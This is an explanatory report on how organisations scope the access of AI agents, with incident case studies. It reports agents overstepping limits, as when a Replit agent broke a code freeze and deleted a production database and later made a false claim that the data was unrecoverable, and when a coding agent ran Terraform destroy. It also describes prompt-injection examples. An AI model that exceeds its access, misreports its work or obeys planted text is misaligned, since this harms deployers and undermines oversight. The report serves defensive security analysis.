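# Integration decisions and AI risk: what organisations connect to their AI agents

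## What is an integration decision?

An integration decision is the choice of whether to connect an AI agent to other software, such as an email, file storage or payment system, and on what terms. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, but an agent with the right connections can send the email, edit the file or pay the invoice itself. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, usually makes the integration decision. The model usually comes from a different company, its developer.

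Organisations have made decisions of this kind about staff and ordinary software for as long as they have had computers, but now the access goes to an AI agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a conventional application ties permission to a known user or transaction. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and tool arguments written by the model can come between the user's request and the final action. Whoever grants the access therefore cannot list in advance what the agent will do with it.

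### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that read from or change something outside the model. It also needs a harness, the software around the model that runs those functions. For example, an online shop might have a customer-support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the following happens.

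1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, along with a list of the available tools: each one's name, a description of it and the arguments it takes.
2. The model produces a structured request to run the order lookup on order 4417.
3. The harness applies whatever checks the shop has set, runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer conversation. This time the model produces a request for a £30 refund, and the harness runs that too.
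5. The loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary message, here a note telling the customer that the money is on its way.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." Claude receives a tool's description and its result, but never the code that produces the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls.

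Every effect an agent has on the world passes through software that somebody configured, though not always the deployer. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the deployer's application normally just reads the result. The harness also doesn't check everything it calls. Codex confines its own shell commands to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, but Bolin warns that tools from outside servers run without that protection and must enforce their own limits.

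The word "harness" has a wider and a narrower meaning. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects. Anthropic's April 2026 post on trustworthy agents uses it only for the instructions and guardrails that a model works under, and counts the tools and the environment separately. The wider meaning suits a discussion of access better, because the software that runs a tool call often also holds the access key.

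### Credentials, scopes and least privilege

A connection is a link that lets an agent reach a system, together with the credential and permissions that come with it. The credential is a password, key or token that proves the agent may use the system. The credential's permission scope is the set of operations and data it allows. One of the shop's keys might only allow the holder to read orders, while another might also allow the holder to refund them and change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Both keys are long strings of characters, so a busy engineer can paste in either without noticing the difference.

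Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation determines whether the caller may take a particular action. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority for the request it is making.

The standard rule for setting scopes is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, though they also had attackers in mind. They also wanted access to be off by default, so that a designer has to justify each permission, and they wanted the system to check every access. They were suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.

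Their first example is like an integration decision, except that the agents are people rather than AI systems. An airline lets both reservation agents and boarding agents make and cancel bookings, but lets only boarding agents print the passenger list. It might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

Connecting an agent used to require custom software for every data source. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a common standard, MCP, as the replacement. A provider of data or services runs an MCP server. The agent's application, the client, fetches a list of tools from the server and calls them by name. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Downloads are a loose measure of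 use, but adding a connection has clearly become routine.

The standard leaves much of the authority question open. The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) allows but does not require a server to show a caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made authorisation optional. It had servers that communicate with the agent's application through local input and output take their credentials from the environment, meaning whatever keys the surrounding computer session already holds. An agent inherits this kind of authority, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls "ambient", without anyone having decided to grant it.

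### What one connection contains

The shop's managers face at least six questions about connecting the agent, not just whether to do it. Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers and 120,000 orders that can still be refunded, at an average of £40 each, and that it carelessly starts by giving the agent its administrator key for the payment provider.

An integration decision includes choosing which systems the agent can reach. If a shop gives its agent the administrator key to its payment account, the agent can access the entire account, including the setting for where the shop's income goes. At worst, it could divert all future takings, a loss with no obvious limit. If the shop connects the agent only to the order records and the refund function, the agent cannot change where the income goes, whatever the model produces.

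The shop also chooses which operations the agent can perform. A refund function that accepts any amount and any card can send money to strangers. The shop could instead supply a function that takes an order number, rejects any amount above what the customer paid, and returns money only to the card that paid it. The largest possible loss is then 120,000 × £40, or £4.8 million, all of it refunded to real customers. That would still be a serious loss for the shop, but a thief would gain very little. Goel uses the term "capability–intent mismatch" for tools that exceed their purpose, such as shell access that lets a code-reviewing agent alter files outside the review.

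The shop also has to decide whose permissions the agent uses. If the agent works under one shop-wide account, any customer who can persuade it to cooperate can access any other customer's orders. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high authority that does for a low-privileged user what that user could not do directly. The problem features prominently in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. If the agent instead uses the permissions of the logged-in customer, the worst case in a typical conversation falls from £4.8 million to £96, because the average customer has 2.4 refundable orders.

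The data returned to the agent matters separately from the operations it can perform. A full order record contains a name, an address, a telephone number and a delivery note typed by the customer, and the agent can repeat any of it to the wrong person. The delivery note is also a problem because the model will read text written by a stranger. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) advise treating anything a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. A lookup that returns only the items, the price and the delivery status removes both problems, but the agent then cannot confirm an address.

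The next decision is which actions need a person's approval. The shop might let the agent issue refunds of up to £50 and have a member of staff approve larger ones. With an average order of £40, most refunds would still go through without review. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it does not specify how to arrange this. Servers can also pause during a call to request confirmation. These checks depend on someone reading the requests. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, so the realistic worst case includes anything a tired employee would approve without reading.

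The last question is whether the shop can undo the action. It can cancel store credit that nobody has spent, but it will struggle to recall a card refund once the customer's bank has paid it out, and it cannot take back a home address it has disclosed. It also matters whether an action is safe to repeat. If a refund request times out and the harness sends it again, the customer may receive the money twice. The Model Context Protocol covers some of these questions with labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. The protocol treats an unlabelled tool as the worst case on all four. The labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

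These figures describe the support agent's connection in isolation. Whether an email search tool, the maintainers' example, is safe depends on what else the agent can reach.

### Error, steering and theft

The worst case sets the size of a possible loss. That loss can happen in three ways.

The model may make a mistake without any attacker involved. The support agent could misread the returns policy and refund orders that do not qualify. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. Real cases include one in 2025, when the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, a task that required only reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent used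 the more powerful command shell anyway. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent may use authority it does not need without an attacker prompting it.

An outsider may also steer the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in what the agent reads that makes it follow the outsider's instructions. A customer of the shop could write in the delivery note that support staff have already approved a full refund. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview. These attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that existing defences try to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't distinguish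 them internally, and suggested viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". SecurityBrief UK reported that, in practice, the NCSC's advice means limiting what a successful injection can achieve by controlling which systems the AI can reach and which actions it can trigger.

The remaining route bypasses the model. For example, a thief finds the agent's payment key in a log file and uses it from a script. The model's training can't prevent this because the thief isn't running the model, and the activity logs record the thief's actions as those of a trusted agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that attackers steal such keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly, and that a thief using an agent's identity avoids its behavioural guardrails.

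Where the shop sets its £50 limit also determines whether the limit still holds if the key is stolen. A limit written into the agent's instructions restrains a model that follows instructions, while one programmed into the harness restrains any model, however confused. A thief using the key elsewhere bypasses both, so the limit restrains the thief only if the payment provider enforces it on the key itself.

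### The thesis, and what "main lever" means

Many security specialists conclude that an agent's risk depends heavily on the access it is given. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." Goel attributes many of the risks of agents in the cloud to excessive tools and inherited authority rather than to new kinds of software flaw.

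The strongest form of the thesis is that the choice of connections, and of the terms on them, is the main way to control the risk from AI agents, and matters more than any property of the model. If an excellent model has broad authority, a single error, planted sentence or stolen key can do everything that authority allows, whereas a bad conversation with a mediocre model that has narrow authority costs the shop £96. On this view, improving the model does not remove this difference, because a better model still makes some errors and still reads text written by strangers, and a thief who has its key can use it without involving the model.

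The agencies described the risk that agents *can* introduce, which is an upper limit. Expected harm also depends on how often things go wrong, which the model's properties affect. Goel's threat model starts from the assumption that risk stems from over-privileged tools, so the paper can illustrate the thesis but not establish it. Anthropic, which develops models and so has a stake in the question, holds that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together.

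"Main lever" is also ambiguous. It can mean the largest cause of harm. Showing that would require knowing how much of the damage in actual incidents narrower access would have prevented with the same model. It can also mean the fix that achieves a given reduction in harm with the least money, delay and lost usefulness. An agent that cannot issue refunds will never issue a wrong one, but the shop will have to hire people to do that work. Or it can mean the part that a deployer controls. Surapani and colleagues assign the selection of models and tools, the policies and the credentials to the deployer. The shop cannot retrain its model, but it can switch to another, and it can replace the agent's key the same day.

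These readings can give different answers. A developer that made its model much harder to fool with planted text might prevent more harm across thousands of customers than any one of them could prevent alone. Each customer could still change only the terms of its own connections.

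## What are AI agents connected to, and with how much authority?

Companies rarely publish what their own agents can access, but they do publish tools for other people's agents. Stein (2026) counted 177,436 of these tools in *How are AI agents used?*, all of which use the MCP standard and appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whereas the available figures on agents' permissions come mostly from companies with a product to sell.

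### What the public tools do

Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and had at least one star, a user's mark of approval, and added more from a registry called Smithery. The search turned up 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, unstarred projects and anything the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged to be documentation or unrelated code, Stein had 19,388 servers with an average of about nine tools each.

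The same model then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read information, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a drone's position. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
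|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read, but most downloads are of tools that act. Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Total downloads also grew, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million.

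Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download counts, and a download records an installation, whether or not an agent ever calls the tool. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs Playwright, Microsoft's server for controlling a web browser, just to read web pages also adds to the total for clicking and typing. A team that sets up a fresh virtual machine every hour may add to the totals every hour. The 65% is therefore not the share of agents' calls that change something. Installations are still quite a good measure of authority, because an agent can usually call the tools that are installed.

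Much of the rise came from tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads. A deployer who allows them may not be deciding on connections one at a time. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies the login, or through code execution if the user supplies an access token. A company that refuses the Drive tool but allows a logged-in browser still gives the agent nearly the same access to those files.

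Software development and IT account for 67% of tools and 90% of downloads in the data. Some of this reflects where Stein looked, since developers are the people who install packages from a command line. On Smithery, whose counts include remote servers, the IT share of uses was 80%. Stein also cites a survey in which 44% of 69 practitioners had deployed agents for finance and banking, while business management, finance and customer service together make up only 5% of downloads. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey counts people rather than installations, but a good deal of financial work may run over connections that public registries don't record.

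Stein judged the stakes using a US government survey in which employees rate how much their decisions affect other people, money and reputation. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, a high-stakes field with many action tools. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase that roughly matched the 36-fold growth in public tools overall. Stein thinks financial regulators should watch these servers, partly because many of the new tools make cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse if made by mistake. In other high-stakes occupations, public tools mostly handle less consequential tasks. For example, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

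These data don't cover private deployments, such as a bank's own connection between an agent and its ledger, or a ready-made connector that an employee switches on in Claude. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The gap could widen if agents start building their own tools as they need them, and Stein expects the method to stop working in that case. Among newly created servers, the share with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

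A list of tools also leaves out the credential behind each one, so it cannot show how much authority an agent has.

### How much authority agents receive

Many agents work through existing accounts, so it helps to know how much those accounts allow. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of the permissions they held. About 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. Most organisations gave administrator rights to around 5% of users, but some gave them to nearly 30%.

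Oso counts each kind of action on each kind of record as one permission. In its example, a sales manager has eight permissions, including viewing, editing, deleting, exporting and sharing the company's sales opportunities. In 90 days she views 15 of the 500 opportunities in the system and edits three. She has used two of her eight permissions, or 25%, even though she opened few of the records. An agent running under her account could delete all 500 opportunities.

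In Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), the 4% is the share of workers who did anything at all in most applications, although Oso presents it as the share of permissions that workers used. Those active workers used 17% of their permissions. If every worker held the same number of permissions, Cyera's figures would mean that about 0.7% of permissions were in use. The 17% is probably the better guide to agents, because a company would normally attach an agent to the account of somebody who uses the application. Such an agent would receive about six permissions for every one the person uses, compared with 25 if the person used only 4%.

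Some unused permissions are also necessary. An accountant who closes the books once a year needs access that would usually count as unused over a 90-day window.

Oso sells software for controlling agents' permissions and Cyera sells data security, so both have a commercial interest in the report's findings. Their sample may still understate the problem, since Oso concedes that it consists of companies that already invest in managing access. The more serious weakness is that the study measured people, not agents. Oso asserts that agents routinely test every capability they have, but supports this with a handful of incidents. Goel's agent sometimes used a command shell it did not need, which is some evidence for the weaker claim that agents sometimes use unnecessary capabilities.

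Whether an agent inherits human permissions depends on whose identity it uses. An agent with a dedicated identity has its own account, with permissions that somebody chose for it. Under a shared identity, several programs use one service account, which tends to accumulate every permission that any of them needs. An agent with a borrowed identity acts as a particular employee and can do whatever that employee can. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) summarises a survey that the industry association ran with Aembit, which sells access management for software. It reports that most agents do not operate as distinct identities. Only 18% of respondents base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. More commonly, they rely on preset automation rules, the permissions of the person making the request, or a shared account.

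Limiting an agent to the requester's permissions, as in the other 82%, can be good practice. It stopped one customer of the online shop from reaching another customer's orders. It works well when the requester is a customer with two or three orders, but badly when the requester is a sales manager who can delete every opportunity in the system.

More worryingly, 68% of organisations in the survey cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If an agent deletes a record, their logs may attribute the deletion to an employee. Nearly three-quarters of respondents also agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, but that is an opinion rather than a measurement. Oso also cites CyberArk, another seller of access products, as reporting that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people.

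All of these companies benefit if buyers believe that agents have too much access. The belief may still be correct, and organisations that are careless with their employees' permissions are unlikely to be strict with software. But none of these studies sampled working agents, listed the permissions each one held and recorded which of them it used.

### How an agent gets money to spend

The crudest way to let an agent spend money is to give it the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. In the simplest arrangement, any program that holds the key can send the entire balance to anyone. A card saved in the agent's browser at least has a credit limit, and the bank may notice odd purchases. A deployer who wants tighter control can use a company card that has a monthly cap or works only at certain kinds of shop, as many employers already do for staff.

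Newer schemes attach the limit to the purchase itself. Google's AP2 does this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale at midnight, for no more than £150 in total. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The shopping agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the basket and one for the payment. They contain the user's constraints, such as the £150 ceiling, and the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent. The specification recommends an expiry time as short as the task allows.
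2. A consent screen shows the constraints to the user, who approves them. This screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
3. At midnight the agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed record of the items and the price.
4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that one basket and signs them with its own key. They include a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the merchant's record, so that nobody can swap the basket afterwards.
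5. The company that holds the user's card details compares the closed payment mandate with the constraints, and releases a payment credential only if they match. The merchant makes the same comparison for the basket. Both checks must also run in ordinary code.

If the user is present at the time of purchase, the consent screen shows the finished basket and the user signs for that instead.

The mandate puts the limit outside the agent's control, as would happen if the online shop's payment provider enforced the £50 refund limit on the key itself. If a confused agent tries to spend £1,500, the card holder's provider will refuse the payment. A thief who steals the open mandate also needs the agent's signing key to use it, and even with both could spend only what the constraints allow.

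Mandates do not ensure that the agent buys the right thing. If planted text leads it to buy £149 tickets to the wrong concert, and the user's constraints did not specify the concert, every check passes. The agent also drafts the constraints, so it could propose a ceiling of £1,500, and a user who signs without reading would have authorised it. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which is meant to stop it making several purchases on one approval. This rule relies on the agent to comply, even though the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a prudent card provider would keep its own count of the purchases made on each approval.

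If the user later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what the user approved, but they do not settle who bears the loss. Accountability for incorrect transactions is one of AP2's stated reasons for having a protocol, yet the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope. The payments company Eco points out that AP2 also does not move any money. A card network, a bank or a cryptocurrency system still has to do that.

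Constraints can cover more than price. According to Vellum's *Google's AP2*, the original version of AP2 also let users set the timing of a purchase and other conditions. The current version lets developers define new types of constraint if they specify how a program should evaluate each one. A limit to named merchants fits this pattern easily because the provider can compare the payee with an approved list and refuse anyone not on it.

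Visa and Mastercard have their own proposals, TAP and Verifiable Intent. The unofficial guide agentpaymentsprotocol.eu reported in May 2026 that AP2 had passed to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, where a working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa was developing common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Adoption still depends on individual payment providers and merchants, so a deployer has to find out which limits its own provider will enforce.

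### The $441,000 transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on X its entire holding of a cryptocurrency named after it. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000. Nobody had hacked the agent. Its owner, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

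After keeping the agent away from money and other people for weeks, Pash got bored and gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and access to trading protocols. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged in replies to its posts.

Then the session crashed because the name of one tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. On his instructions, the agent read its old conversations. It relearned that it gave tokens away, but not that it already held millions of them. A stranger asked for four solana, a cryptocurrency, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token and checked the balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new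 purchase and sent them.

The loss is hard to value. The $441,000 figure is the market price multiplied by a very large number of tokens, and selling that many at once would probably push the price down. The tokens had cost Pash almost nothing, and the publicity generated trading fees. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, considerably more than he had put in.

Pash attributes the payment to a memory failure. The agent had never written its balance to a file, and the crash bypassed the routine that should have saved important facts. His account of the bug is fair, but he mentions no limit on the size of a transfer. A $500 cap enforced by the wallet would have blocked this payment even with the same model and the same crash, and it would have interfered with few of the agent's usual gifts. The cap would need a reliable price for the token, which is hard to get when strangers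 created the token that week. Keeping the donated tokens in a separate wallet would have been simpler.

A different model might also have avoided the mistake. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the transfer offline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did not repeat the mistake in any of 60 sessions, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, did. The rebuild may not capture quite the same error, because the paper describes the hazard as a token amount in the wrong unit, whereas Pash blames a forgotten balance.

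Wallets are also exposed to deliberate attacks. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes one in which an attacker used a message in Morse code to extract tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

### Machinery and actions that nobody can undo

No bank can reverse a blockchain transfer, which makes it more like opening a valve than deleting a file. If an agent deletes a file or a database, staff can restore it from a backup and lose mostly time and recent work, provided the backup exists and the agent had no access to it. Nobody can back up the contents of a chemical tank, or money that now belongs to a stranger, so the controls on such connections have to work before the agent acts.

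Whether anyone can undo an agent's action matters more than whether the action affects data or machines. Staff can correct a bad thermostat setting within the hour, but an agent cannot take back a medical record it has disclosed. A deployer might therefore reasonably let an agent adjust an office's heating without giving it control of the fire doors, even though both belong to the same building system.

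The most detailed official advice here is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means programmable systems that sense or change the physical world, including industrial control, building management, fire control and physical access systems such as door locks.

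The guidance divides an industrial site into levels. Sensors, motors and valves are at the bottom, followed by local controllers, then the systems operators use to supervise a process or a whole site, and finally the business network. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models trained on sensor data typically run in the operational levels, while language models typically run in the business network and may use data exported from the lower levels. An agent in the business network might read a copy of a generator's vibration readings and propose a maintenance date, but it could not stop the generator.

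The agencies want to keep it that way for anything that affects safety. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models are unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also recommend limiting how far any AI can actively control equipment without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it.

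For data, the agencies prefer that the plant push information out and that the AI system have no standing access inwards. A power station could send readings every minute to an outside server, where the agent would analyse them. A model acting in error, or a thief with the agent's credential, would then have no permanent route from that server back into the control network. If an AI system does help run a process, the agencies want a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. That fallback requires operators who still know how to run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode those skills.

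Even a read-only agent can contribute to physical harm. An operator who trusts a reading the agent made up may damage equipment, and frequent false alarms make people less attentive to real ones. The operator may also not have chosen to connect the AI. The guidance notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and advises buyers to demand details of the AI and the ability to turn it off.

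The advice is voluntary and rests on little evidence. CISA and its partners argue from engineering principles and a table of established and potential uses, but do not count how many sites have connected language-model agents to equipment. Stein found a public server for drone navigation, and the classification has a category for tools that move robotic arms or laboratory equipment. But industrial tools are so scarce in the data that Stein groups them with healthcare, logistics, public safety and others, which together make up 5% of tools and about 1% of server downloads. There is even less evidence on buildings and robots specifically.

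Incident records are little help in judging the risk of connecting agents to control systems. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 into ten settings, none of which is industrial control, buildings or robots. This may be because few operators have made such connections, or because those who have do not publish what goes wrong. The case for keeping agents away from control systems therefore rests on how bad a failure could be, since there is almost no record of how often failures happen.

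## What went wrong in the best-documented incidents?

Between July 2025 and October 2026, AI agents deleted a company's live database, an online course platform and hundreds of emails, and were involved in an outage at Amazon. Thieves used an AI sales agent's credentials to copy companies' customer records, and hijacked an AI tool during a very large cryptocurrency theft. Most of the evidence about these six cases comes from victims and vendors, who know the details but have reputations to protect. This matters most when judging the cause, because a customer may blame the model for a failure that its vendor attributes to a bad setting.

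### SaaStr's production database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent about nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from requests in plain language. Around 18 July the agent deleted the production database, which the live app uses. According to SaaStr, it contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

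Replit had granted the access without Lemkin's knowledge. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the platform used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent with access to the test data could also erase the live data. SaaStr writes that its team never imagined the test and live data would share a database. This is a reasonable defence, since Replit advertised the product to people who cannot code.

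Lemkin had tried to restrain the agent with instructions. A file in the project contained an instruction to make no changes without permission, and he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the software. Neither could block a command. The agent ran a command that applies changes in the code to the database, and later produced a message saying that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. Fortune (2025) and others repeated this explanation, but a model's account of its own action is generated text, not a log. According to the message, the database appeared empty before the agent ran the command, which also leaves the order of events unclear. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm that the agent had deleted production data.

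The loss was smaller than the headlines implied. According to the agent's output, the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described this feature as covering database changes. heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but that is roughly how long SaaStr says he had spent on the app before the deletion. Since he recovered the data, the lasting loss was probably much less. Lemkin called the app a demo, though one with real data in it.

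Masad promised separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he also said that the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, which may explain the false statement about recovery. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and the published app to the production database. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "honestly a little annoying", and another suggests pointing the live app back at the development database, which would undo the protection.

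Separate databases would have prevented the deletion even with the same model, but they would not have enforced the code freeze. Lemkin posted that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after he had complained about it (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). A better model might have obeyed him, but newer models are not a dependable fix. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions.

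### The DataTalks.Club course platform

Lemkin was a novice using a product that hid how its databases were set up, but Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, teaches Terraform, the program that destroyed his platform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. It lists everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

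In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev says that on 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, where he already hosted the course platform. The agent worked with his access to that account. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had switched off its requests for permission.

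1. Claude Code advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build all of it again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it partway.
3. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. A destroy command would have been fairly safe at this point, because the new state file listed nothing else.
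4. Grigorev copied the old state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked it over the current one, which he did not notice. The list now contained the live course platform.
5. The agent had trouble removing the duplicates one by one and proposed the destroy command as a cleaner method. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the servers and the network, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. It also deleted the automatic backups, because AWS removes these with the database they belong to. Amazon had a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it after a 24-hour outage. He was left with a support plan that adds about 10% to his cloud bill.

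The small setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blamed for the loss, only partly explains it. The missing state file produced the duplicates, but the destroy command did not put the live database at risk until the old file arrived.

Grigorev's two accounts also differ on what he told the agent. In the interview, he says he told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. In the original post, he mentions only telling it to delete the duplicates. He takes responsibility in both accounts and does not think Claude is at fault. But if he did ask for a list, and the agent then switched to a command that deletes everything at once, the model deserves more of the blame than he gives it.

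A more careful model could have prevented the deletion. Terraform can list beforehand what a destroy command would remove, and a live database on that list would have been reason enough to stop. But the same model had given him good advice about an hour earlier, and he overruled it.

Narrower access would have been more reliable. The agent needed permission to delete infrastructure because its job was to clean up, but only for the new website. A credential limited to a separate AWS account would have kept it from accessing the course database, whatever the state file contained. Grigorev agrees in principle that an agent should have no way to reach production, but he kept one account because he works alone and did not want the extra administration.

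After the incident, he split the two projects in Terraform, moved the state file to shared storage and turned on deletion protection for the database. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and tests every night that a copy can be restored. He stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands, and began reviewing and running each plan himself. He concedes that someone with enough access could still switch off the deletion protection, so it protects well against accidents but much less against deliberate deletion by an agent or a thief.

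### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and uses itself. In December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused the outage, citing anonymous sources inside Amazon. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* relays their claims. Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the Financial Times report, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

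| Point at issue | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that a person or program can take on |
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Why the change was possible | Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
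| An earlier outage | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, was involved | No second event affected AWS |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon did deny a second event, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event in question had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

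The two sides disagree more about what to call the failure than about the access. Both describe an agent or engineer with more authority over a live system than the situation required. Amazon argues, correctly, that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same role. But an engineer fixing a fault in a live system would probably not begin by deleting the system. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage resulted from both the role's permissions and the model's choice to delete the system.

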